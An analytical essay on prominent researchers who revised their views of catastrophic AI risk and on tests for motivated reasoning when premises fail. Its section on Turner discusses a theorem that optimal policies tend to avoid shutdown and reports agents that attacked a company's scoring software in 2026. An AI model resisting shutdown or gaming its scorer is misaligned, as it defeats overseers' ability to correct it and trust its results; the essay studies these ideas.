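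Since August 2026, the AI Futures Project's forecasts have assumed that AI advances as fast as is technically feasible, with no government intervention to slow it. This makes them somewhat harder to check, because the group could blame a slowdown if the predicted systems arrive late. But a six-month pause would excuse a delay of only about six months, so the forecasts can still be checked if someone records how long the pause lasted. The group also publishes estimates of how much AI speeds up programmers' work and how fast the leading company's revenue will grow. Outsiders can check the revenue estimate long before any superintelligence exists, but to check the effect on programmers they depend largely on companies' surveys of their own staff.

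## Researchers who changed their minds about the risk

LeCun shared the 2018 Turing Award with Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, and for years all three thought superhuman AI was a long way off. OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022 and GPT-4 in March 2023. Within months Hinton and Bengio were warning that AI might wipe out humanity, while LeCun kept telling people not to worry. The cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter changed his mind at about the same time.

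### Hinton

Hinton was calmer about the risk earlier mostly because he thought human-level AI was far off. In 2015 he told Nick Bostrom that he didn't expect it before 2070, and he was already gloomy about what governments would do with it. According to TIME, his long timeline came from a technical belief: he had always thought that the brain was better than the machines he was building, and that the machines would improve as they became more like it.

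In February 2023 Geoffrey Hinton had what he called a "slow eureka moment" and decided that digital intelligence might already be better than the brain, though smaller. He left Google that May. Fortune (2023) quotes him as saying he had "suddenly switched" his views on whether machines would become more intelligent than people. Popular Science's *‘Godfather of AI’ quits Google to talk openly about the dangers* reports that he had thought this was "30 to 50 years or even longer away" but no longer did.

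One of his reasons was how much a language model could store. A human brain has roughly 100 trillion connections, and he put the largest language models at about a trillion. Yet GPT-4 knew thousands of times more than any one person, he said in an interview that RNZ (2024) reported. He had helped to invent the method developers use to train neural networks, and he suspected that it was better than whatever the brain uses.

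This is weaker evidence than it appears, because Hinton also said that GPT-4 had thousands of times more experience than any person. A system that needs thousands of times more experience to learn thousands of times more facts may store knowledge very compactly, but it doesn't learn more from each example. LeCun drew the opposite conclusion from much the same comparison, because a child learns a great deal from far less text.

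Hinton's other reason was that identical copies of a network can pool what they learn. People have to teach one another slowly, but 10,000 copies of one model can each train on a different part of the internet and then combine the changes to their weights, so that every copy gains what all of them learned.

Neither reason shows that a machine would try to take over. For that, Hinton relied on an older argument, instrumental convergence, which did not depend on anything about ChatGPT. In *Why the Godfather of A.I. Fears What He's Built*, Rothman (2023) quotes him summarising it as the idea that almost any goal is easier to achieve with more control. Hinton had changed his mind about how soon this would matter. According to AI Business' *Going Beyond Sci-Fi*, he told a conference in May 2023 that he used to think the existential risk was "way off" but now found it "serious and fairly close".

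Geoffrey Hinton has changed his mind about remedies. In 2023 he said nobody knew how to prevent AIs from wanting control. By August 2025 he was proposing that developers give them something like a mother's instincts, though he still warned that AI could lead to humanity's downfall (Shein, 2025, *Godfather of AI Proposes Maternal Programming Amid Dire Warnings for Humanity*).

### Bengio

In *Personal and Psychological Dimensions of AI Researchers Confronting AI Catastrophic Risks*, Bengio (2023) denied telling the BBC that he felt "lost" over his life's work. He then explained his change of mind much more fully than Hinton had.

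He had already read a draft of Stuart Russell's 2019 book *Human Compatible* and understood its argument that people might lose control of superhuman AI. But he thought that human-level AI was "decades to centuries away" and that society would enjoy large benefits long before then. The systems in his laboratory were too incompetent to seem like much of a threat. He also expected human-level AI to work quite differently from existing methods, which made it hard to design safety mechanisms in advance. That was a reason to delay safety research, but not to think that human-level AI would be safe.

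When ChatGPT came out, Bengio looked for its failures and found some that seemed to confirm that AI was still far from "system 2" abilities, psychologists' term for slow, deliberate reasoning. Within a month or two he was impressed anyway, and GPT-4 then reasoned noticeably better. He thought OpenAI had probably kept the same basic design and mainly used more computation and more or better data. This counted against his own papers, in which he had argued that deliberate reasoning needed components that existing systems lacked. He had also spent two years on a method that might supply those components, so he now saw two ways AI could become capable of deliberate reasoning.

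He now estimated, with 90% confidence, that human-level AI would arrive in 5 to 20 years. Counted from August 2023, that means 2028 to 2043, so nobody can yet say whether he was right.

He also accepted Hinton's argument that human-level machines would quickly become superhuman, because computers communicate so much faster than people. Speech carries about 39 bits a second. If a model has a trillion weights of 16 bits each, reading them aloud at that rate would take

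1.6 × 10¹³ bits ÷ 39 bits per second ≈ 4.1 × 10¹¹ seconds ≈ 13,000 years

whereas a link that carries 400 billion bits a second would transfer them in 40 seconds. The comparison flatters the machines somewhat, since a good teacher passes on a theory in an hour without reciting the contents of her brain.

Bengio then read more safety research and concluded that nobody knew how to make an AI agent controllable. He also worried about misuse, because fine-tuning could cheaply turn a harmless model into a malicious one, and a program called AutoGPT had already turned a chatbot into an agent that could act on the internet.

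### Bengio's testimony about his motives

Bengio also tried to explain why he had not worried sooner. He wrote that he had been "somehow looking the other way" about misuse and catastrophe. He argued that people want to see themselves as good and their work as useful, so they tend to brush such thoughts aside or find "comfort in reassuring arguments". In an interview with TIME, he compared the discovery to thinking all his life that he had acted well, then being told he had been building a bomb.

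This is unusually direct testimony that motivated reasoning occurs among leading AI researchers. It reflects badly on Bengio, which is some reason to believe it. But he wrote it after changing his mind, when he had to explain how he could have read Russell's argument in 2019 and carried on as before. People in that position often remember their old reasons as excuses. His sentence about comforting arguments is also a generalisation about human nature, and he didn't identify any study or argument he had rejected because he disliked its conclusion.

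A sincere belief that human-level AI was a century away would explain much of the story, because he could then accept Russell's reasoning and still sensibly work on something else. He changed his estimate within months of seeing strong evidence against it, which is roughly what an unbiased person would have done. Wishful thinking may still have helped sustain that belief. To separate the two explanations, someone would have to compare how carefully he checked arguments for long and short timelines before 2023, and his recollections can't provide that comparison.

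Bengio wrote that bias was probably still affecting his thinking, and he mentioned a 20-month-old grandchild who was often on his mind. His feelings could therefore have pushed him towards alarm as well as away from it. In *FAQ on Catastrophic AI Risks*, he says that he would "really like to be convinced that we need not worry".

### Hofstadter

The earlier article by Douglas Hofstadter, who wrote *Gödel, Escher, Bach*, made a claim about AI's understanding and did not offer reassurance about catastrophe. *Artificial neural networks today are not conscious, according to Douglas Hofstadter*, published in The Economist in June 2022, described the absurd questions he and a colleague had asked GPT-3. When they asked when Egypt had been transported across the Golden Gate Bridge for the second time, the model gave a date in October 2017. Hofstadter called it "cluelessly clueless" and said it had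 no concepts behind its words. He thought machine consciousness was at least decades away, but warned readers that his record as a forecaster was unimpressive.

Other people soon pointed out a weakness in the test. GPT-3 continued whatever text it received, so after a list of questions with confident answers, it was likely to give another confident answer. When told in the prompt that some questions were nonsense, the model could often pick them out.

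A year later, in a podcast interview posted in June 2023, Hofstadter said that "everything that I used to believe" was being overturned. He had once expected machines to take hundreds of years to approach the human mind, but now he was torn between five years and 20. He found it "certainly conceivable" that AI would destroy humanity, and thought that even if it didn't, people might become as insignificant compared to it as cockroaches are compared to people.

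He mentioned a long series of surprises, from chess through Go and translation to GPT-4. It particularly bothered him that signals pass through these language models in one direction only, because he had never imagined that deep thinking could come out of such a design. But this is true only of the computation for a single token. The model then runs again on its own output, which makes a loop, so his old belief that thinking requires loops may hold up better than he supposed.

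Hofstadter's reversal was also less sudden than his two public statements suggest. Melanie Mitchell, his former doctoral student, recorded in a 2019 book that he told Google engineers in May 2014 that he was "terrified". He mainly feared then that intelligence and creativity might prove easy to mechanise, which would diminish what he most valued in people. By 2023 he feared that machines would overtake people very soon, and possibly destroy them. He still did not admire chatbots. The Decoder (2023), which counted him among the "doomers", also published his complaint that treating such systems as reliable authorities was "a deep mistake".

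In July 2025 Hofstadter seemed to move part of the way back. In a letter that Marcus published in *Are LLMs starting to become sentient?*, Hofstadter answered someone who believed that a chatbot had become conscious. He called a particular kind of excited chatbot prose "empty and flat" and found nothing in it that resembled genuine thinking. The letter doesn't mention catastrophe, so it is evidence that he still doubted one sort of claim about machine minds, but not that he had stopped being afraid.

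### Chollet

François Chollet, who created the ARC-AGI tests, changed his mind about the technology but did not announce that he had changed his mind about catastrophe. In 2017, while working at Google, he published *The Implausibility of Intelligence Explosion*, in which he argued against fearing runaway self-improvement because intelligence depends on its surroundings and self-improving systems run into bottlenecks. He gave the example of science, where the number of researchers had grown enormously while the pace of discovery had stayed roughly steady.

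He also thought language models could do little with unfamiliar problems. In June 2024 he told Dwarkesh Patel that OpenAI had set back progress towards AGI by perhaps 5 to 10 years, partly by drawing everyone's attention to language models. GPT-4o's score of about 5% on his first test, which asks for the rule behind a few coloured grids, supported his view of language models at the time.

That December OpenAI's o3 scored 75.7%, and 87.5% with about 172 times as much computation. Chollet called it a genuine breakthrough and wrote that people would have to revise their intuitions about what AI could do. He also said o3 wasn't AGI, because it still failed some very easy puzzles. He expected it to do badly on the next version of the test. In 2025 he said he had shortened his forecast for AGI from about ten years to about five.

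None of these statements included an estimate of catastrophic risk, so there are no earlier and later estimates to compare. He had no obvious obligation to give one. His mistaken belief was about unfamiliar puzzles, while his 2017 essay based its reassurance on bottlenecks outside the machine. A system that can solve every grid puzzle may still have to wait for a laboratory experiment to finish. But AGI in five years leaves less time for precautions than AGI in ten, so his new forecast is less reassuring than his old one.

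### Turner, who moved the other way

Alex Turner, an AI safety researcher, helped build part of the case for worrying about AI risk and then argued that people were reading too much into it. His best-known paper, *Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power* (2021), gave a mathematical version of instrumental convergence. A policy is a rule for what to do in each situation, and an optimal policy earns the most reward possible. Turner and his co-authors proved that in many environments, for most ways of assigning rewards, optimal policies keep options open, which often means avoiding shutdown.

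A small example shows why. A machine can switch itself off, which leads to one final state, or stay on and choose among n others. If somebody assigns each state a reward at random from the same range, each state is equally likely to have the highest one, so

P(staying on is optimal) = n / (n + 1)

With nine other states, the optimal policy avoids shutdown nine times out of ten, whatever the machine is for.

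In a 2022 essay, *Reward Is Not the Optimization Target*, Turner argued against applying this result to real AI. A network trained with rewards need not seek reward, or find the policy that earns the most of it, so a theorem about optimal policies is little guide to what training will produce. Turner added warnings to his older posts, and he declared in the title of a 2024 essay that many arguments for existential risk from AI were wrong. Barnett, for a different reason, had lowered his estimate of how hard it would be to specify human values. He thought language models had made it easier.

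Turner's objection weakens an argument for danger, but he said that it didn't prove AI safe. A network may resist shutdown for reasons his theorem didn't cover, such as having learned that finished tasks earn reward. The agents that attacked OpenAI's scoring software in July 2026 worked against the controls around them. Turner could reply that training had strengthened whatever habits produced high scores, as his essay implies it would. The incident still makes it harder to treat such behaviour as a product of bad theory.

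### Who revises, and who notices

Hinton, Bengio and Hofstadter were well informed, and they gave up a reassuring view of AI because of evidence that was available to LeCun too. Hinton worked at Google and may have seen unreleased models, but Bengio and Hofstadter cited chatbots that anyone could use. This doesn't mean LeCun should have changed his mind as well, because Hinton and Bengio had relied heavily on advanced AI being far off, whereas LeCun also argued that AI could be designed to obey and would have no urge to dominate. ChatGPT provided little evidence for or against those two arguments.

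These cases are also a poor guide to how developers behave. Bengio and Hofstadter were academics, and Hinton spoke out at 75 as he left Google, saying he wanted to be free to do so. Someone in mid-career at a laboratory would have more to lose by making the same announcement.

Researchers who keep their views attract less attention than those who change them. The New Yorker's *The Philosopher of Doomsday* (2015) describes one such researcher, Tomaso Poggio of MIT. He had said that machines able to describe a picture would need at least 20 more years of basic research. A month later, Google announced a system that wrote captions such as "Two pizzas sitting on top of a stove top". Poggio answered that it only associated objects with words and did not understand what it saw. He admitted that human intelligence might work the same way, in which case he was wrong, and asked how anyone could decide.

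Suppose that 1,000 researchers thought the danger was remote in 2022, and that 50 of them later became alarmed. If half of those 50 say so in public, and only 1% of the other 950 publish a defence of their old view, a reader will find 25 people who changed their minds and about 10 who didn't, and may conclude that most of the field changed its mind when only one researcher in 20 did.

Changing one's mind also doesn't make the new opinion correct. Hinton's warning relies on instrumental convergence. Turner had published the best-known theorem supporting that idea, but by the time Hinton left Google, Turner had spent nearly a year telling people not to rely on the theorem.

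## Whether a conclusion that outlives its premises shows motivated reasoning

People often keep a belief after learning that the evidence for it was fake, even when they have no reason to want the belief to be true. A speaker who keeps reassuring the public after a technical claim fails may therefore be arguing towards a conclusion he wants, or he may just be reluctant to change his mind, as people ordinarily are. He may also be right to keep his conclusion if the failed claim was never one of his reasons for it.

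### Beliefs that survive their evidence

*Perseverance in self-perception and social perception* (Ross, Lepper and Hubbard, 1975) reports two experiments, one with 60 schoolgirls and one with 144 women at university, in which participants tried to tell real suicide notes from fake ones. The researchers told each participant that she had done well or badly, then explained that they had fixed the result at random beforehand. Participants accepted this, but their ratings of their own ability still leaned towards the false result. Observers in the second experiment also kept their false impressions, which vanity can't explain because they were judging someone else. Participants generally gave up their mistaken views of themselves if the researchers also explained how such impressions persist.

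Anderson, Lepper and Ross (1980), in *Perseverance of Social Theories*, chose a topic in which students had almost no personal interest. They gave Stanford undergraduates the files of two firefighters, one successful and one not, with each firefighter's answers to a test of willingness to take risks. In half the pairs the risk-taker was the better firefighter, and in the other half the cautious one was. They then told two-thirds of the students that the files were invented, and asked the students to estimate what percentage of risky answers good and bad firefighters would give.

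The table shows the estimate for good firefighters minus the estimate for bad ones, in the second of two experiments. Each group had ten students.

| | Files favoured risk-takers | Files favoured the cautious | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Not told that the files were invented | 54.0 | −57.4 | 111.4 |
| Told, after writing an explanation of the pattern | 39.0 | −35.3 | 74.3 |
| Told, without writing an explanation | 39.5 | −14.0 | 53.5 |

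The two groups of students differed only in their files, so the gap between them should have vanished once they knew that the files were worthless. About half of it remained, or two-thirds among students who had written an explanation. The extra effect of writing could be due to chance on this measure, but it was statistically significant when the researchers combined this measure with two others.

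Risk-takers might make better firefighters because the job requires running into burning buildings, or worse ones because it requires thinking first. Once a student has an explanation like this, the pattern seems likely even without the files. One student who had seen the file of a successful risk-taker warned the researchers that "it will be impossible to convince anybody that the true relationship is negative". Technical reassurances often come with a similar explanation, such as that machines have no drives because they have no evolutionary history. The explanation may be correct, but it will sound just as convincing after a failed prediction as before.

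Anderson and colleagues were careful about calling this irrational. An invented file might remind a student of real evidence, or draw her attention to a cause she had overlooked, and she could then reasonably keep part of her new belief. But the researchers had led two groups to opposite beliefs, and both groups kept them, so at least one group must have been wrong.

Corrections work better when people take an active part in them. Studies cited in *Effective mitigation of the belief perseverance bias after the retraction of misinformation* found that people cling less to a belief after writing an explanation for the opposite claim. *Improving debriefing practices for participants in social science experiments* reports that standard corrections were especially likely to fail on partisan subjects, where people held stronger beliefs. A fuller correction, after which participants had to affirm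 that the material was false, returned participants to their original beliefs.

### How experts excuse failed forecasts

The students had minutes to reconsider and no reputation to protect. The psychologist Philip Tetlock followed professionals for almost 20 years, asking them for the probabilities of political and economic events, such as a government keeping power. They typically had doctorates, and their experience averaged 12 years. Collins summarises the resulting book in *Tetlock's Expert Political Judgment*. Tetlock divided the experts into "hedgehogs", who apply one big idea everywhere, and "foxes", who combine many smaller ones. When events surprised them, foxes changed their opinions by about 59% of the amount that Bayes' rule required, and hedgehogs by about 19%. In some exercises, hedgehogs changed their opinions in the wrong direction.

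The experts excused their forecasts by saying that the event had nearly happened, that they had made "the right mistake" because it was better to be safe than sorry, or that the forecast needed more time. When Tetlock adjusted the scores to allow for such excuses, the hedgehogs still did worse. Such excuses can be sound, but almost none of the experts who asked for credit for a near miss offered the same credit to rivals who had predicted an event that didn't happen. Many also remembered giving the actual outcomes higher probabilities than they had, which left them with less to explain.

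*Bayesian or biased?* compared changes in political beliefs with an unbiased Bayesian benchmark and found little evidence that clever people are more prone to motivated reasoning because they are good at inventing excuses. People who did better on a test of analytic thinking ended up closer to the benchmark. This weakens one possible reason for thinking AI researchers are especially prone to motivated reasoning.

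People on both sides of the debate about AI are also hard to persuade. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, brought together specialists and superforecasters for four months of discussion and gave them incentives to share their best arguments. The specialists were more pessimistic, particularly about AI, and neither group materially changed the other's mind.

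### How far confidence should fall

Suppose that someone is 90% sure of a technical premise. She gives "no catastrophe" a probability of 95% if the premise is true and 60% if it is false. If q is her confidence in the premise, then

P(no catastrophe) = q × 95% + (1 − q) × 60%

With q at 90%, the total is 91.5%. If the premise then fails completely, q drops to zero and she should fall to 60%, which raises her estimate of the chance of catastrophe from 8.5% to 40%, nearly five times as high. If the premise only becomes doubtful, she should move by 3.5 points for every ten points of confidence she loses in the premise. After a complete failure, someone who moved as far as Tetlock's foxes would stop at about 73%, and someone who moved as far as his hedgehogs would stop at 85.5%.

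Now suppose she stays at 91.5% and insists that nothing else has changed. If 91.5% is right when the premise is false, then her 60% was wrong. The right figure for a true premise must also be 91.5%, because the two have to average to the 91.5% she started with. In that case the premise never supported her conclusion, and she shouldn't have offered it as a reason. Otherwise, the premise did support her conclusion and she has failed to revise it. An outsider would see the same 91.5% either way, and in practice seldom sees a number at all.

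The listener has a different problem. If he believed her because of the premise, he has lost his reason, whatever she privately relied on.

### Innocent explanations and tests for them

A speaker may have had a second argument all along, in which case losing the first lowers her confidence in the conclusion by less than it otherwise would. Suppose two independent arguments are each 90% likely to be sound, and that she is 95% confident in the conclusion if at least one is sound and 60% confident if both fail. The chance that at least one is sound is 99%, so her confidence starts at 94.65%. When one argument fails, it falls to 91.5%.

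When someone keeps a conclusion after one of the grounds for it fails, the obvious test for motivated reasoning is whether she stated her other ground before the failure. LeCun passes this test because he argued in 2019 that machines would have no urge to dominate, years before his claims about language models failed. The grounds must also be independent. If the failure of the first ground lowers the probability of the second from 90% to 50%, the person's confidence in the conclusion should fall to 77.5%, even if she stated both grounds in advance.

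A speaker can also give an argument before critics respond but rely on it more afterward. The AI Futures Project's main argument for faster-than-exponential growth was in its original write-up, but the project relied on it much less before critics found errors in the forecast. Whoever applies the test therefore needs to record how much a speaker relied on each argument beforehand, as well as whether she mentioned it.

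Some premises only illustrate a point, as when Clegg called language models "vast textual databases". One test is to delete the premise from the original statement and see whether a reason for the conclusion remains. In Clegg's case a reason does remain, because his main point was that Llama 2 was too weak to be catastrophic.

Another test is to see how the speaker treated good news about the premise. In the example above, proof that the premise is true would raise her estimate from 91.5% to 95%. That small likely gain exactly balances the large unlikely loss:

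90% × 3.5 points = 10% × 31.5 points

A speaker who cites the absence of something as evidence for a conclusion has to count its later appearance against that conclusion. Sacks counted the absence of runaway self-improvement against the doom narratives, so he can't dismiss later signs of self-improvement as a detail.

A speaker whose claim fails may say that he meant something narrower, which is fair if he had already drawn the distinction. LeCun had separated plain language models from systems that search among many candidate answers before OpenAI released its first reasoning model. Yudkowsky's side can point to Bensinger's 2013 essay, which held that a machine might understand people's wishes and not care about them. Both distinctions came early enough, but the narrower claims must also still support the conclusion. Yudkowsky's does, since a machine that understands and doesn't care is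 still dangerous. LeCun's supports much less than his original claim did, because it covers so few current products.

Reassuring new evidence may arrive at about the same time as a premise fails. To get back from 60% to 91.5% confidence that no catastrophe is coming, the speaker needs evidence that is about seven times as likely if she is right as if she is wrong. She should be able to name that evidence, and she should have been willing to count the opposite result against her conclusion. A laboratory trial in which language models failed to help novices might support a reassurance about biological weapons, but not one about loss of control.

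A person may keep a conclusion simply because changing her mind is hard work. *On the Variational Costs of Changing Our Minds* (2025) models this effort as a penalty that grows with the informational distance between the old belief and the new one. It suggests that apparent irrationality may be a trade-off between accuracy and that penalty. A researcher who would have to rethink 20 years of work could then resist evidence whichever way it points. If so, she wouldn't be resisting because she wanted a particular answer, but her old estimate would be no more accurate.

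To detect motive itself, an experimenter has to rule out this kind of stubbornness. *The Fake News Effect* (2020) describes a way to do it, which would work with AI forecasts:

1. Ask a participant for a figure that she thinks the true answer is equally likely to exceed or fall short of, such as the next time horizon that METR will publish.
2. Show her a message that the truth is higher, or that it is lower. The message comes from a source that is always right or one that is always wrong, and she doesn't know which.
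3. Ask her how likely it is that the source is the reliable one.

She has just said that higher and lower are equally likely, so neither message gives her any information about the source. If she trusts "lower" more than "higher", her preference has affected her judgment. Stubbornness can't explain the difference, because both messages fit her old belief equally well.

*Does Partisanship or Arguing Activate Political Motivated Reasoning?* (Little and Nunnari, 2025) uses the order of information to test for motivated reasoning, since by Bayes' rule the same facts should lead to the same belief in any order. A company could try this on its own reviewers by showing some of them a paper's methods before its conclusion about risk, and others the conclusion first. If the two groups ended up with different opinions of the methods, knowing the conclusion had probably affected how they read the paper.

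### The cases compared

Nobody has run such experiments on the speakers in the public dispute, so the only evidence is what they said and when they said it. The table applies the four questions to the main cases.

| Speaker | Claim and date | Conclusion about risk | What happened to the claim | What the speaker then said about risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google's research managers (developer) | December 2020: the Parrots paper ignored work on efficiency and bias | The paper wasn't fit to publish; no estimate of risk | Partly fair, though the draft cited some such work | 2022: Google researchers predicted that training emissions would shrink |
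| Clegg (developer) | July 2023: language models guess words and are "quite stupid" | Llama 2 is safe to give away | Right about the output, wrong about databases | No later statement to compare |
| LeCun (developer) | 2022–2024: text can't teach common sense; reasoning needs a new design | Dangerous AI is far off | His table example and design forecast failed; robots still lag | October 2024: "complete B.S."; much the same in 2026 |
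| Andreessen (investor) | June 2023: AI has no goals, only what people design into it | AI won't decide to kill people | The July 2026 break-in weakened it | No later statement to compare |
| Sacks (investor and official) | August 2025: no model is pulling away or improving itself | The doom narratives "were wrong" | Right about clustering; progress sped up | September 2026: the risks "can be managed" |
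| Nadella (developer) | Before late 2026: larger models will need little special effort to align | Control will be fairly easy | He gave it up | Late 2026: alignment won't "just fall out" |
| Hinton (developer) and Bengio (academic) | Until 2022: human-level AI is decades away | The danger is remote | Both gave it up | 2023: AI might wipe out humanity |
| Bender (academic) | 2022: training one model emitted 284 tons of CO2 | Large models do environmental harm | 88 times too high, and it described a search | 2023: the harms of AI are already here |
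| Marcus (outside critic) | March 2022: scaling limits may be near | Don't trust deep learning where errors kill | Wrong about the timing | September 2026: "I doubt the world is ready" |
| AI Futures Project (outside critic) | April 2025: about a 55% chance of a superhuman coder by the end of 2027 | Prepare for powerful AI soon | Corrections cut it to about 30% | Still urges preparation |
| Yudkowsky (outside critic) | 2007: nobody can write down everything people want | A powerful AI would probably pursue the wrong goal | Language models weakened it | 2023: almost as worried as before |

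Outside critics and AI developers have both kept conclusions after the premises failed. Marcus and the AI Futures Project kept recommending precautions, and LeCun kept dismissing the threat. Marcus has the easiest defence, because his advice never depended on scaling having stopped. LeCun's reassurance did depend partly on dangerous AI being far off, so he should have softened it somewhat. But a phrase like "complete B.S." is too imprecise to show whether he did, and others can check for such a change only if a speaker gives a probability.

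Sacks did change what he said, but his newer argument is about whether to pause AI development rather than whether AI is safe. The fear that a pause would let China get ahead could be a good reason not to stop even if AI were very dangerous, so it can't replace a failed reason for thinking AI is safe. His remark that the risks can be managed could replace it if he explained how.

Clegg and Andreessen leave the fourth question unanswered, and silence after a premise fails may mean anything from a private change of mind to a lack of interest. Google didn't base a stated reassurance on its complaint about the Parrots paper, so the complaint can't show whether the company keeps reassurances after their premises fail.

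### Companies, individuals and money

In the Google case, unlike the others, emails and interviews record what managers did to particular papers, so an investigator can check whether they applied the same rule to all of them. But unequal treatment would not prove motivated reasoning, which happens in a person's mind. A manager could block a paper she privately thought correct because bad publicity would hurt the company, and she would not be deceiving herself. When individuals argue in public, as LeCun and Sacks do, their statements show their reasons but very little about how carefully they examined the other side's.

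Financial interest is an imperfect guide to whose reasoning is motivated. Nadella gave up a reassurance that helped his company sell AI, and LeCun's doubts about language models predate the company he has built on them. Critics also have reputations to protect, and a forecast is hard to abandon when a reputation is built on it. Bender gained nothing financially from leaving an old emissions figure on a slide.

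A financial interest is still a good reason to check a claim, but it doesn't show that the interest led to the claim. In the model behind *Good News Is Not a Sufficient Condition for Motivated Reasoning* (2020), a person who is generally prone to motivated reasoning may still judge a particular question as a Bayesian would, because that question doesn't provoke it. As the title states, an answer being good news isn't enough to provoke it.

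How firmly someone holds a conclusion also doesn't show how strongly they wanted it to be true. *Biased Agents, Extreme Beliefs* (2026) distinguishes people who spread their confidence over competing explanations from people who adopt whichever explanation fits best. Suppose the evidence favours "language models lead to human-level AI" over "language models are a dead end" by 52 to 48, and a slight preference shifts this to 49 to 51. Someone who spreads her confidence moves by three points, while someone who adopts the best fit changes sides completely. The second person will then sound as certain as someone with a much stronger bias.

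### Cases chosen for their failures

These cases are not a random sample. Most are well known because a claim failed or an opponent said it had, so they can't show how often developers or critics are wrong. They might still show how people respond to a failure, but only if the failures became well known regardless of the response, which is doubtful. Journalists are less likely to cover a researcher who quietly lowers her estimate after a premise fails than a celebrity who keeps publicly defending the original conclusion.

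A fair comparison would start before anyone knew the results. Researchers could collect every technical claim about risk that developers and critics published in one year, and have readers mark which ones supported a conclusion. A few years later, other people would record which claims had failed and what each speaker then said. Suppose that after a failure, 70% of speakers on one side keep their conclusion unchanged and 40% on the other do. To have an 80% chance of detecting that difference at the usual level of significance, the study would need about 42 failed premises on each side. If one claim in five fails, it would have to collect about 210 claims from each. The table above has only 11 rows, and several of those claims have only weakened or were never given up under pressure from a clear result.

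### Motive and truth

Even proof that a speaker's conclusion came from wishful thinking wouldn't make it false, but it would change how much weight his testimony deserves. Suppose a reader thinks there is a 60% chance that AI won't cause a catastrophe, and an expert then tells her that it won't. If the expert would say so 90% of the time when it is true and 30% of the time when it is false, her estimate should rise to about 82%. If he would say so whatever the evidence, her estimate should stay at 60%. If she thinks he is equally likely to be either kind of expert, it should rise to about 69%.

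None of these figures is below 60%. Learning the expert's motive only returns her to the estimate she held before he spoke, unless experts tend to reassure people more when the danger is real. A reader who concludes that a model is dangerous because the company had a financial reason to call it safe has overcorrected.

The discount for an expert's motive also applies only to claims that a listener has to take on trust. Once she has checked his argument herself, his motive stops mattering, as with Nozick's search for mistakes in arguments against free will. Someone who suspects Yudkowsky of being attached to his conclusion can reasonably ignore how certain he sounds, but still has to answer his arguments.
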